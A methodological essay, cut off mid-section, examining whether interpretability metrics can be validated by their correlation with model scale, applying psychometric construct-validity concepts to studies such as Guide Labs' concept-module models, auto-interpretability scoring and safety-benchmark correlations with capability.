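# Construct Validity of Interpretability Metrics Validated by Correlation with Scale

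## Interpretability metrics, model scale and the meaning of validity

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work, for example by identifying which words in a prompt drove an answer, what an internal component represents, or which training documents influenced an output. An interpretability metric scores a property such as how understandable a network is or how well an explanation matches what the network does. Researchers can't observe these properties directly, so anyone who proposes a metric needs to argue that it tracks the property. One popular argument relies on model size. Researchers compute the score for small and large models, find that it rises or falls smoothly with size, and treat the trend as evidence that the score measures what its name suggests.

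Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and their terms apply here. A *construct* is a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from measurements. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of that construct.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) is a recent example of the argument from size. It describes language models with an extra layer, the concept module, between the main network and the output. The module splits the model's internal state into a part built from a library of more than 33,000 human-labelled concepts, a part built from concepts the model learned on its own, and a remainder. Each labelled concept has its own vector, and because the output layer is linear, one can compute which words that vector promotes most. A separate language model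 then rates how well those words match the concept's label and description, on a scale from 1 to 5. The company calls the average rating "known concept alignment".

The rating rises with training compute across three orders of magnitude in both architectures the company tried, reaching 3.77 for the largest model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. Three companion scores also improve. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, concludes that by these metrics the model becomes easier to understand as it grows.

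The small models in this family differ from the large one in more than size. The concept library stays the same size throughout, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the whole model at 10 million parameters and about 4% at 8 billion. Madsen and colleagues think this imbalance inflates the prediction error of their smallest models. It could also lower their alignment ratings, in which case part of the upward trend would reflect the module's shrinking share. Comparing the ratings also assumes that a 3.5 stands for the same amount of alignment in a small model as in a large one, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance.

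### Models, methods and single explanations

An interpretability metric can score a model, an explanation method or a single explanation. The alignment rating scores a model, while most metrics in the field start with a method or a single explanation.

An *input attribution* gives each word in a text a number for its contribution to a model's output. If a classifier labels the review "the plot is not good" as negative, a sensible attribution would put a lot of weight on "not". The list of numbers is a single explanation, and the procedure that produces it, such as following gradients back to the input or deleting words one at a time, is a method. A *training-data attribution* gives such numbers to training examples instead. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the attribution might rank an encyclopedia article about Canberra highest. Researchers could check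 this by retraining the model without the article and seeing whether the answer changes, but retraining a large model is far too expensive to do often.

Other explanations concern the inside of the network. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a combination of a few active features out of many. One feature might be active on legal citations and hardly anywhere else. To grade a feature without a human reader, researchers show a language model passages where the feature is active and ask it for a description, such as "citations of court cases". A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The *auto-interpretability score* measures how well it predicts. One common version is the AUROC, the probability that the second model ranks a random passage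 where the feature is active above a random one where it is inactive, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These scores depend a good deal on which models write and score the descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for the 100 most important features of an SAE on Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. When a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model scored them, the mean was 0.551, barely better than guessing. Swapping the roles raised it to 0.669, with the same network and autoencoder. The gap nearly vanished (0.732 against 0.743) for an autoencoder trained with one dominant direction of the activations routed around it, so the size of this effect also depends on the features being tested.

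A *faithfulness test* uses the model's behaviour to assess an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. For the film review, the tester deletes the word that the attribution ranks highest and measures the change in the probability of "negative". If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, while deleting "plot" leaves it at 0.88, the attribution has passed a modest test. However, a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and some of the drop may come from that difference. Madsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with diffusion models that learn by filling in masked words, so a missing word is ordinary input to them.

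An auto-interpretability score measures how well an explanation fits a single feature. The mean score of a hundred features can look like a grade for the autoencoder, and a comparison of such means across networks can look like a grade for the networks. The averaging is sound, but a claim about explanations has become a claim about autoencoders or networks. A higher mean in a larger network might reflect cleaner features, or only an autoencoder that happened to suit that network better.

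### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" is ambiguous as well. It can mean the number of parameters *P* (the adjustable weights), the number of training tokens *D* (the word pieces the model reads during training) or the training compute *C*, which counts arithmetic operations. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb ties them together:

C ≈ 6PD

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, so this estimate gives 6.5 × 10²² operations. Madsen and colleagues report 7.6 × 10²², from a fuller count that includes the attention layers and the concept module.

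Madsen and colleagues trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets, so within a budget the larger models were trained on fewer tokens. When they fitted the alignment rating to parameters and tokens separately, tokens accounted for most of its improvement with scale. The contribution of parameters was negligible in one of the two architectures, the autoregressive models, which predict each word from the ones before it.

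Other studies vary only the number of parameters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. In the Pythia family, where all models are trained on the same mixture of text for the same number of tokens, these shared neurons become more selective as model size increases. Dravid and colleagues consider this consistent with neurons that each represent one concept, but describe their selectivity measures as proxies.

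A *model family* is a set of models of different sizes trained by nearly the same recipe. Families like Pythia offer about as clean a comparison as the field has, but parameter count never changes alone, even within a family. A language model has a width *d*, the number of values in its internal state at each word, and a depth *L*, the number of layers. The parameter count of the main network grows roughly as *d*²*L*, so doubling the width quadruples it and doubling the depth doubles it. Designers usually increase both. Prediction error also falls along a fairly regular curve as parameters and training tokens increase.

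The *weight norm*, usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is less predictable. A square matrix with *n* rows and entries of typical size *s* has norm *ns*. Common initialization schemes make *s* proportional to 1/√*n*, so the norm starts at around √*n* and is larger in wider models. Its final value depends on the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty on large weights.

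Any of these can be a *confound*: a variable other than the construct that changes with scale and also moves the score.

### What psychologists ask of a test

An employer who wants a test to predict job performance only needs to correlate test scores with performance, because performance is the *criterion*, the outside standard that the employer cares about. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case in which no available criterion is good enough to define the quality the test is meant to measure.

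Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation, but it doesn't settle whether the test measures proneness to anxiety or something else, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which counts against ambition. The case for anxiety rests on the whole pattern, including the absent correlations, which matter as much as the ones found. Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the system of laws a researcher uses to predict such correlations, and they argue that a claim of construct validity requires one. This network is still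 underdeveloped for interpretability, and researchers disagree about what observable consequences should follow from one model being more interpretable than another.

Children's scores on intelligence tests should rise with age, and test makers choose questions partly on that basis. Yet Cronbach and Meehl warn that a question correlating .95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", since children of different ages should overlap in intelligence. The same warning applies to an interpretability metric that correlates that strongly with parameter count.

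They also remark that if coaching raises a pupil's test score without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training a network on a metric is a kind of coaching, and this worry applies to three of the four Guide Labs scores. Training minimizes two of them, concept loss (errors in detecting labelled concepts) and concept independence loss (overlap between the labelled and the discovered concepts). It also shrinks the remainder that the concepts leave unexplained, which raises concept contribution, the share of each prediction that flows through the concept module. It would be surprising if these scores got worse with more compute. Only known concept alignment has no training term of its own, which makes it the most interesting of the four.

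Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the demand for a pattern into a table. *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not merely track some other construct. To get both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods each and correlates everything with everything. This is one corner of the invented example that Campbell and Fiske used:

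| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (.89) | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | .51 | (.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | **.57** | .22 | (.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | .22 | **.57** | .68 | (.94) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, or how closely each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The bold numbers are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. At .57, they are well above the .22 for pairs that share neither trait nor method. But traits A and B correlate at .51 when method 1 measures both and only .22 when the methods differ, so a good part of the .51 comes from the shared method. The problem is worse with method 2, where the two traits correlate at .68, higher than the .57 between two measurements of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske thought this was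 probably the usual situation in research on individual differences.

For interpretability, trait A might be how understandable a model's features are and trait B its general capability, with a language-model grader as one method and an experiment on human readers as the other. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" whose subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another and mostly correlated more strongly with those of an ordinary mental alertness test. Campbell and Fiske treat this as the classic case of invalidation by too high a correlation, because the data gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate trait. An interpretability score could similarly turn out to measure general capability.

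### Reliability is something else

Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from validity, which requires agreement between methods as different as possible. The jump in the Pythia-1.4B features' score when the graders swapped roles is a reliability problem, and it doesn't seem to be an isolated one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of auto-interpretability scores, so a score this noisy can't be a very valid measure of any trait.

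A steady score can also be invalid, because it may consistently measure the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At a comparable setting for all seven, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Chen and colleagues compare an instrument that is merely stable to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The Guide Labs alignment rating also relies on a language-model judge, though matching word lists to labels is probably easier than judging scientific claims.

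### Where validity belongs

In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that the several kinds of validity psychologists spoke of were really one. He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. Correlations with a criterion and checks on a test's content are kinds of evidence for that judgment. Messick also named two ways a measure can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that it covers too little of the construct, and *construct-irrelevant variance* means that it picks up something else. The alignment rating is vulnerable to both. It covers only the words a concept vector promotes, and a model could have tidy word lists while activating the concept in the wrong places. The rating may also vary with the judge's familiarity with a topic. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and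 Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more serious failure in auto-interpretability scores.

The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association and two partner organizations, takes a similar position. It treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and requires separate support for each new interpretation. This approach is useful for interpretability metrics. A rating of 3.77 might be good evidence that concept vectors promote fitting words but poor evidence that an engineer could predict what the model will do next, so asking whether the rating is valid without specifying an interpretation conflates two separate claims.

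Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, disagree with this approach. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, and correlations are at best evidence of it. Faithfulness plausibly meets the requirement that the attribute exist, because something did produce the model's output and an explanation can get it right or wrong. Interpretability meets it less clearly, since how understandable a network is depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. If interpretability is not a single attribute, no trend across model sizes can show that a score measures it.

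We can use both sides without settling this dispute. The definition of construct validity given earlier follows the *Standards*, and Borsboom and colleagues add a question to ask about any metric: how would a change in the construct cause a change in the metric's value?

### The same standards in AI evaluation

Chen and colleagues credit Jacobs and Wallach with bringing this vocabulary into machine learning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that the vocabulary had been adopted unevenly. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed these down by keyword, by an automated screen and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about each remaining paper.

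Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. About a third compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement, at .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

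Of the review's eight recommendations, the most relevant to scale is to measure only the phenomenon of interest. Bean and colleagues point out that complicated instructions or a strict answer format can penalize weaker models for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They advise testing those side skills separately and adjusting for them. The review covered capability benchmarks, where such a confound at least reflects some capability, whereas for an interpretability metric general capability is itself the most likely confound.

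## What a correlation with scale can show

The argument from size has three premises:

1. The property changes with scale in a known direction.
2. The score changes in the same direction.
3. Nothing else that changes with scale would have moved the score that way.

If all three premises hold, the score tracks the property. A plot of scores against model size supports only premise 2. Premise 1 needs support from theory or from an independent way of observing the property, and premise 3 needs controls.

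Premise 1 is shaky for interpretability. A larger network has more room to give each concept its own neuron or direction, which should make it easier to understand, but it also computes more complicated things, which should make it harder. A researcher can therefore find a reasonable theory to fit the result whether the metric rises or falls with scale. Premise 3 is also shaky, because many other things change along with parameter count.

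A rise with model size is weaker evidence that a metric is valid if invalid metrics often rise too. Suppose that 90% of valid metrics rise with size, and so do 80% of invalid ones, because so many other things rise with size. Someone who started at even odds that a metric is valid should raise that probability to 53% after seeing the metric rise, or lower it to 33% after seeing it fail to rise. If only 10% of invalid metrics rose, the same rise would justify a probability of 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show that most of the dispute is about premise 3.

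### One plot, two uses

Suppose that one unit of log size changes the property by *a*, that one unit of the property changes the score by *b*, and that size also changes the score by *c* through other routes. The slope of the plot is then

slope = *ab* + *c*

We would see a slope of 0.3 if *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, where the metric is valid and the property improves with size. We would also see it if *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, where the property doesn't change with size, or if *a* = −0.3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.45, where the property gets worse even though the score improves.

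A researcher can assume values for *a* and *c* and infer *b* to validate the metric, or assume values for *b* and *c* and infer *a* to find out whether larger models are more interpretable. Either inference can be sound, but the same slope can't support both, because each inference assumes the other's conclusion. The Guide Labs article is titled *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, which is a claim of discovery, so the ratings behind it need support from something other than their own rise with compute.

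Researchers could avoid this circularity by validating a metric on networks whose interpretability they had established by other means, then applying it to a new family. They would still have to assume that *b* and *c* carry over.

### The best case for a trend

A trend with model size can still be evidence that a metric is valid. Psychologists accept known-groups evidence, where a test separates groups that ought to differ on the property it measures. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Going to church isn't the same as having the attitude, but a scale that didn't separate the two groups would have been seriously doubtful. An interpretability metric would be similarly doubtful if it rated a hand-built network with labelled parts no higher than an ordinary one. Model sizes make weaker known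 groups than churchgoers and non-churchgoers, because nobody has established whether the larger or smaller models in a family are more interpretable.

A trend is also more persuasive when the theory predicts something that a confound would not. Predicting only that the score will rise is weak, and fitting a smooth curve with three free parameters afterwards adds little. A theory that neurons mix concepts because the network has more concepts than neurons might predict that the score levels off once the network is wide enough, and that doubling the number of concepts in the training data doubles the width at which this happens. It's hard to see why falling prediction error alone would produce the second effect. Researchers have to make such predictions before seeing the results. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, an online set of criteria for research on circuits (the parts of a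 network that carry out a particular task), asks them to state a metric, a threshold and a dataset before collecting evidence. It says that no published circuit paper is known to have done so.

Epidemiologists look for a dose-response relation, in which more of the cause brings more of the effect. In scaling studies, the dose is model size. Because experimenters choose the dose, these studies may provide stronger dose-response evidence than most epidemiology. If they train a family of models that differ only in width, then width causes the change in the score. But validation requires varying the property the metric is meant to measure. A closer analogue would hold size fixed and make the network more or less interpretable in graded steps.

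### Intelligence tests and age

Test designers have chosen questions by age since at least 1908, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon arranged the tasks in their intelligence scale by the age at which most children could do them. Anne Anastasi's textbook *Psychological Testing* treats a rise in scores with age as necessary but not sufficient for a valid test of children's intelligence. A test on which ten-year-olds do no better than five-year-olds probably doesn't measure intelligence. But height and weight also rise with age, and neither is a measure of intelligence.

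Binet and Simon also had much better grounds for premise 1 than interpretability researchers do. Any parent or teacher could see, without a test, that older children reason better than younger ones. Researchers have no comparable everyday knowledge of how a network with 1 billion parameters differs from one with 10 billion.

Test makers could also compare children of the same age. Lewis Terman, who revised the scale for American use in 1916, checked scores against teachers' estimates and progress at school. Psychologists used the age trend to screen their tests, but the intelligence quotient of that period removed most of the trend from the score by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. The equivalent check for an interpretability metric would be whether higher scores go with explanations that work better among models of the same size.

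### A common cause

The problem with height is easy to put in numbers. Let *Z* be log parameter count, *S* a metric's score and *P* the property, all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that *S* and *P* each correlate 0.9 with *Z* and have nothing else in common:

*S* = 0.9*Z* + 0.436*e*₁

*P* = 0.9*Z* + 0.436*e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise. *S* and *P* share only *Z*, so they correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which most researchers would be delighted to report for a new measure. The *partial correlation* is the correlation that remains once size is held fixed:

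(*r*SP − *r*SZ × *r*PZ) / √((1 − *r*SZ²)(1 − *r*PZ²)) = (0.81 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0

Among models of the same size, the score carries no information about the property.

Real studies are in a worse position because nobody observes *P*. Researchers can measure the correlation between score and size, but they have to guess the correlation between property and size from theory. Together, these two correlations only limit the correlation between score and property to a range. If both are 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1. At 0.62, the score ranks models of any given size exactly backwards, despite its positive correlation with the property overall. This matters because people often want to use a metric at a fixed size, for instance to choose between two autoencoders trained on the same network.

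Weaker trends provide even less evidence. If two measures each have a correlation with scale below about 0.71, their correlation with each other could be zero. According to Madsen and colleagues' figures, scaling curves explain 49% to 75% of the variance in the Steerling scores, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.87.

Adjusting for size removes the problem only if size is the common cause. Suppose general capability drives both *S* and *P*, and that *S*, *P* and log parameter count each correlate 0.9 with it. *S* and *P* still correlate 0.81 with no direct connection. But their partial correlation given parameter count is 0.45, because parameter count is an imperfect stand-in for capability. A researcher who adjusted for parameters but not for training tokens could easily mistake that 0.45 for evidence of validity.

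### Few models, and related ones

This reasoning assumes that we know the correlations, but model families are usually too small to estimate them precisely. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. At the usual 5% significance level, a study of eight models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.85 or higher. For a partial correlation that adjusts for model size, the true value must be about 0.89 or higher.

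Few studies report the smallest correlation they could reliably detect. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026), which audits training diagnostics for multimodal models, is an exception. It reports a minimum of 0.362 for its 63 training configurations. It also reports 0.178 for 252 checkpoints, but that figure is more doubtful because the checkpoints are four snapshots of each configuration. If snapshots of one configuration correlate 0.8 with each other, the 252 checkpoints carry about as much information as 74 independent ones.

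Models from one family are related in the same way, because they share training data, vocabulary and recipe. Pooling several families gives more models, but it can also reverse a trend. Here is an invented example:

| | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 100 million | 0.50 |
| Family A | 316 million | 0.45 |
| Family A | 1 billion | 0.40 |
| Family B | 10 billion | 0.80 |
| Family B | 32 billion | 0.75 |
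| Family B | 100 billion | 0.70 |

Within each family, the score falls as model size increases. When the two families are pooled, the score correlates +0.79 with log size because family B has both larger models and higher scores.

The standard remedy is to subtract each family's mean from both variables before correlating them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) does this for models that researchers gave a hidden quirk to test whether interpretability tools can find it. The families are three kinds of quirk, some far more conspicuous than others. One of the tools, the logit lens, converts an intermediate layer's activations into word predictions. Even after the subtraction, the quirk was easier to find with the logit lens in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). Perhaps more capable models are easier to read with this tool, or perhaps some training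 recipes make a model less capable and also make its quirk harder to find. Subtracting family means can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Measurement invariance across sizes

Even a precisely estimated trend can mislead if measurement invariance fails. For models of size *k*, we can write

score = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ × property + error

Psychologists check three conditions in order. *Configural invariance* means the same construct underlies the measurements in every group. *Metric invariance* also requires *b*ₖ to be the same in every group, so an extra unit of the property always adds the same amount to the score. *Scalar invariance* requires *a*ₖ to be the same as well, so a network with none of the property gets the same score whatever its size.

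Mechanistic Validity applies these conditions to neural networks and requires at least metric invariance before anyone compares models. But metric invariance is not enough to interpret a trend in average scores. Suppose *b* is 0.5 for both a small and a large model, so metric invariance holds, but *a* is 0.20 for the small model and 0.35 for the large one. If the property falls from 0.6 in the small model to 0.5 in the large one, the score still rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

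A full test needs several measurements per model and many models of each size, which interpretability researchers rarely have. The site suggests subtracting the score of an untrained network of the same size. This removes *a*ₖ if training leaves it unchanged, but it doesn't remove differences in *b*ₖ. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* adds a transfer test, in which a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 Small has to beat chance on GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M. Passing would be good evidence that the classifier picks up something the models share, but it wouldn't establish that the score has the same zero point or unit in both.

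The error term can also change between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports how well auto-interpretability scores agree across different collections of text, with 1 for perfect agreement. For detection scores, where a language model judges which passages activate a feature, agreement was 0.151 in Pythia-160M and 0.414 in Apertus-8B. Two measures can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If these agreement figures are used as reliabilities, detection scores could reach a correlation of only about 0.39 in the smaller model and 0.64 in the larger one, even with a criterion measured without error. A researcher could mistake that difference for an increase in the metric's validity with model size. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the difference. For a related score called fuzzing, the larger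 model had lower agreement (0.018 against 0.076).

### Generalization measures

Researchers who study generalization ran into these problems earlier, but they have a big advantage because they can observe the property they care about. A network's *generalization gap* is the difference between its accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. A generalization measure is meant to predict that gap without using new data, for example from the size of the weights or from how much perturbing them changes the loss.

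In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested 40 such measures. They trained image classifiers with every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. For each measure they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as the generalization gap, −1 if it ranks every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

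The same study also included a measure that uses a network's depth and is otherwise random. Across the whole pool, this measure has a τ of 0.362. When only networks that differ in a single setting are compared, its average τ over the seven settings falls to 0.11. The path norm, a serious candidate that adds up products of weights along the routes through a network, has a pooled τ of 0.373, barely higher than the depth-based measure's. Its average over the single-setting comparisons is 0.311, and only this average shows that the path norm captures more than depth. Interpretability studies that pool models of many sizes usually report something like the pooled τ.

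Jiang and colleagues then tested how much information a measure gives about the gap when some of the settings are already known. On their scale from 0 to 1, a measure built from the largest singular values of each layer (roughly, how much the layer can stretch its input) scored above 0.20 given any single setting other than depth, but 0.08 given depth, so most of its predictive power came from depth. This test does not fully control for confounding, because they could condition on at most two settings at a time for computational reasons, and conditioning on all seven would have left nothing to predict.

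*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) objects to the averaging. It argues that a theory of generalization should hold everywhere it is meant to apply, and that a good average can hide complete failure in particular cases. The paper compares 24 measures over about 1.6 million pairs of training runs, each pair differing in one setting, and looks at each measure's worst case. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting. This standard is harsh because a measure that fails for one unusual change scores as badly as one that fails for all of them. The paper therefore also reports how each measure does over most of the settings, and some do well there.

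Their result for width bears directly on premise 1. Only 328 of the 4,000 available comparisons between networks of different widths showed a difference in generalization larger than the noise, so generalization barely changed with width. A measure with a steep, clean trend across widths would have been tracking something else, but without the actual generalization gap for comparison, the trend might have looked like evidence that the measure worked.

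Trends with the amount of training data can be just as misleading. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on increasingly large samples of clothing images. With one common optimizer, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it began near 0.1 and did not move consistently in one direction. Reducing the second optimizer's learning rate to a tenth restored the large values and produced a steep fall. Test error was nearly the same in all three setups. A trend found under one training recipe may therefore be evidence about that recipe only.

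Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the test with corrupted images and found that a measure that predicts the generalization gap on clean images doesn't reliably predict it on corrupted ones. Results also varied by architecture. Measures of how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.355 with the gap on corrupted images in one architecture, but only 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two.

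### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, the closest large study of language models, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and based each model's capability score on the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then computed rank correlations between the capability score and a range of safety benchmarks, flipping signs where necessary so that higher always meant safer. For the 21 models with usable estimates of training compute, they also computed rank correlations between compute and the safety benchmarks.

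| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
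| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate with capability strongly enough that a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

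Calibration is their most instructive case. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, correlated 0.955 with accuracy across the chat models, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated only 0.201. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to a calibration error. For answers given with the same confidence, that term is their accuracy times one minus their accuracy. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. The calibration error is zero for both, but the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Someone comparing their Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the more accurate model is better calibrated. An interpretability metric could contain a similar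 hidden accuracy term, and reading its formula may be an easier way to find it than training more models.

The study by Ren and colleagues is a limited test of validity. They call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, but with 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68. The upper end is a typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. The models also come in families, which makes the effective sample smaller than 26. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it lacked established benchmarks, so their results apply to interpretability metrics only by analogy.

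A high correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. WMDP has the strongest correlation in the table, as expected, because it tests for dangerous knowledge and more capable models know more. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can capture a real safety property that improves as models grow. In that case, they advise working on problems that scaling won't solve. This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it doesn't establish what the benchmark measures.

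### Size as a cause of capability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, includes model size in the analysis and tries to keep it from being mistaken for a capability. The data are the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between two tasks is 0.64. Kearns fits a curve of each task's score against log parameter count and subtracts it, which lowers the average correlation to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

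A *factor model* explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved factors, here taken to be capabilities. In an ordinary factor model with five factors, one dominant factor covers 72% of the variance the tasks share. Earlier researchers interpreted such a factor as general ability, while Kearns argues that it's mostly a proxy for size. In the alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some measurement error. It also replaces straight-line relations with S-shaped ones. This model has no dominant factor, and its three largest factors cover 41%, 36% and 14%.

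This seems to result from the change to an S-shaped curve rather than from the size variable, which Kearns gives much of the credit. In the thesis's own comparison, an S-shaped model without the size variable already splits the variance 41%, 37% and 14%. The original dominant factor also shared less than half its variance with log size (R² = 0.474), which is rather little for a proxy.

Adding the size variable improves AIC and BIC, two indices that weigh fit against complexity, but it makes the absolute fit slightly worse, with the χ² measure of misfit rising from 1,547 to 2,127. That increase deserves more attention than it gets in the thesis. The structured model uses five coefficients to account for the relation between size and all 19 tasks, so it in effect assumes that size affects tasks only through the capabilities. These 14 extra constraints would raise χ² by about 14 through chance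 alone, but it rose by 580. Size probably does affect some tasks directly, which would violate scalar invariance. Even small violations would show up in a sample this large, so they may not matter much in practice.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict performance on a task left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task. The 4,395 models are also not independent. Another team using the same leaderboard reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. Kearns warns against interpreting the statistical model causally because it relies entirely on observed scores.

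### Adjusting away a real effect

Controlling for size can also do harm. If larger networks really are more interpretable, subtracting the size trend removes the biggest real differences in the data and leaves small ones that noise can easily obscure. Adjusting for accuracy is even riskier. A network might predict well partly because it represents concepts cleanly, and the adjustment would then remove some of the property the metric is supposed to measure.

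If a metric is perfectly valid, its score is the property plus random noise. With a reliability of 0.8, and a property that correlates 0.9 with log size, the score would correlate 0.89 with the property overall but only 0.66 among models of the same size (the partial correlation). A study would need about 17 models to have an 80% chance of detecting this partial correlation. A study of eight models would miss it about two times in three.

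## Studies that report better scores in larger models

Guide Labs describes its scaling study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. However, the four budgets that Madsen and colleagues list for models with a concept module run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these, but it's a diffusion model with no autoregressive counterpart, so the autoregressive trends cover only the 31-fold range.

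### How the concept module produces its scores

The concept module splits the main network's hidden state for each token, a list of *d* numbers called *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

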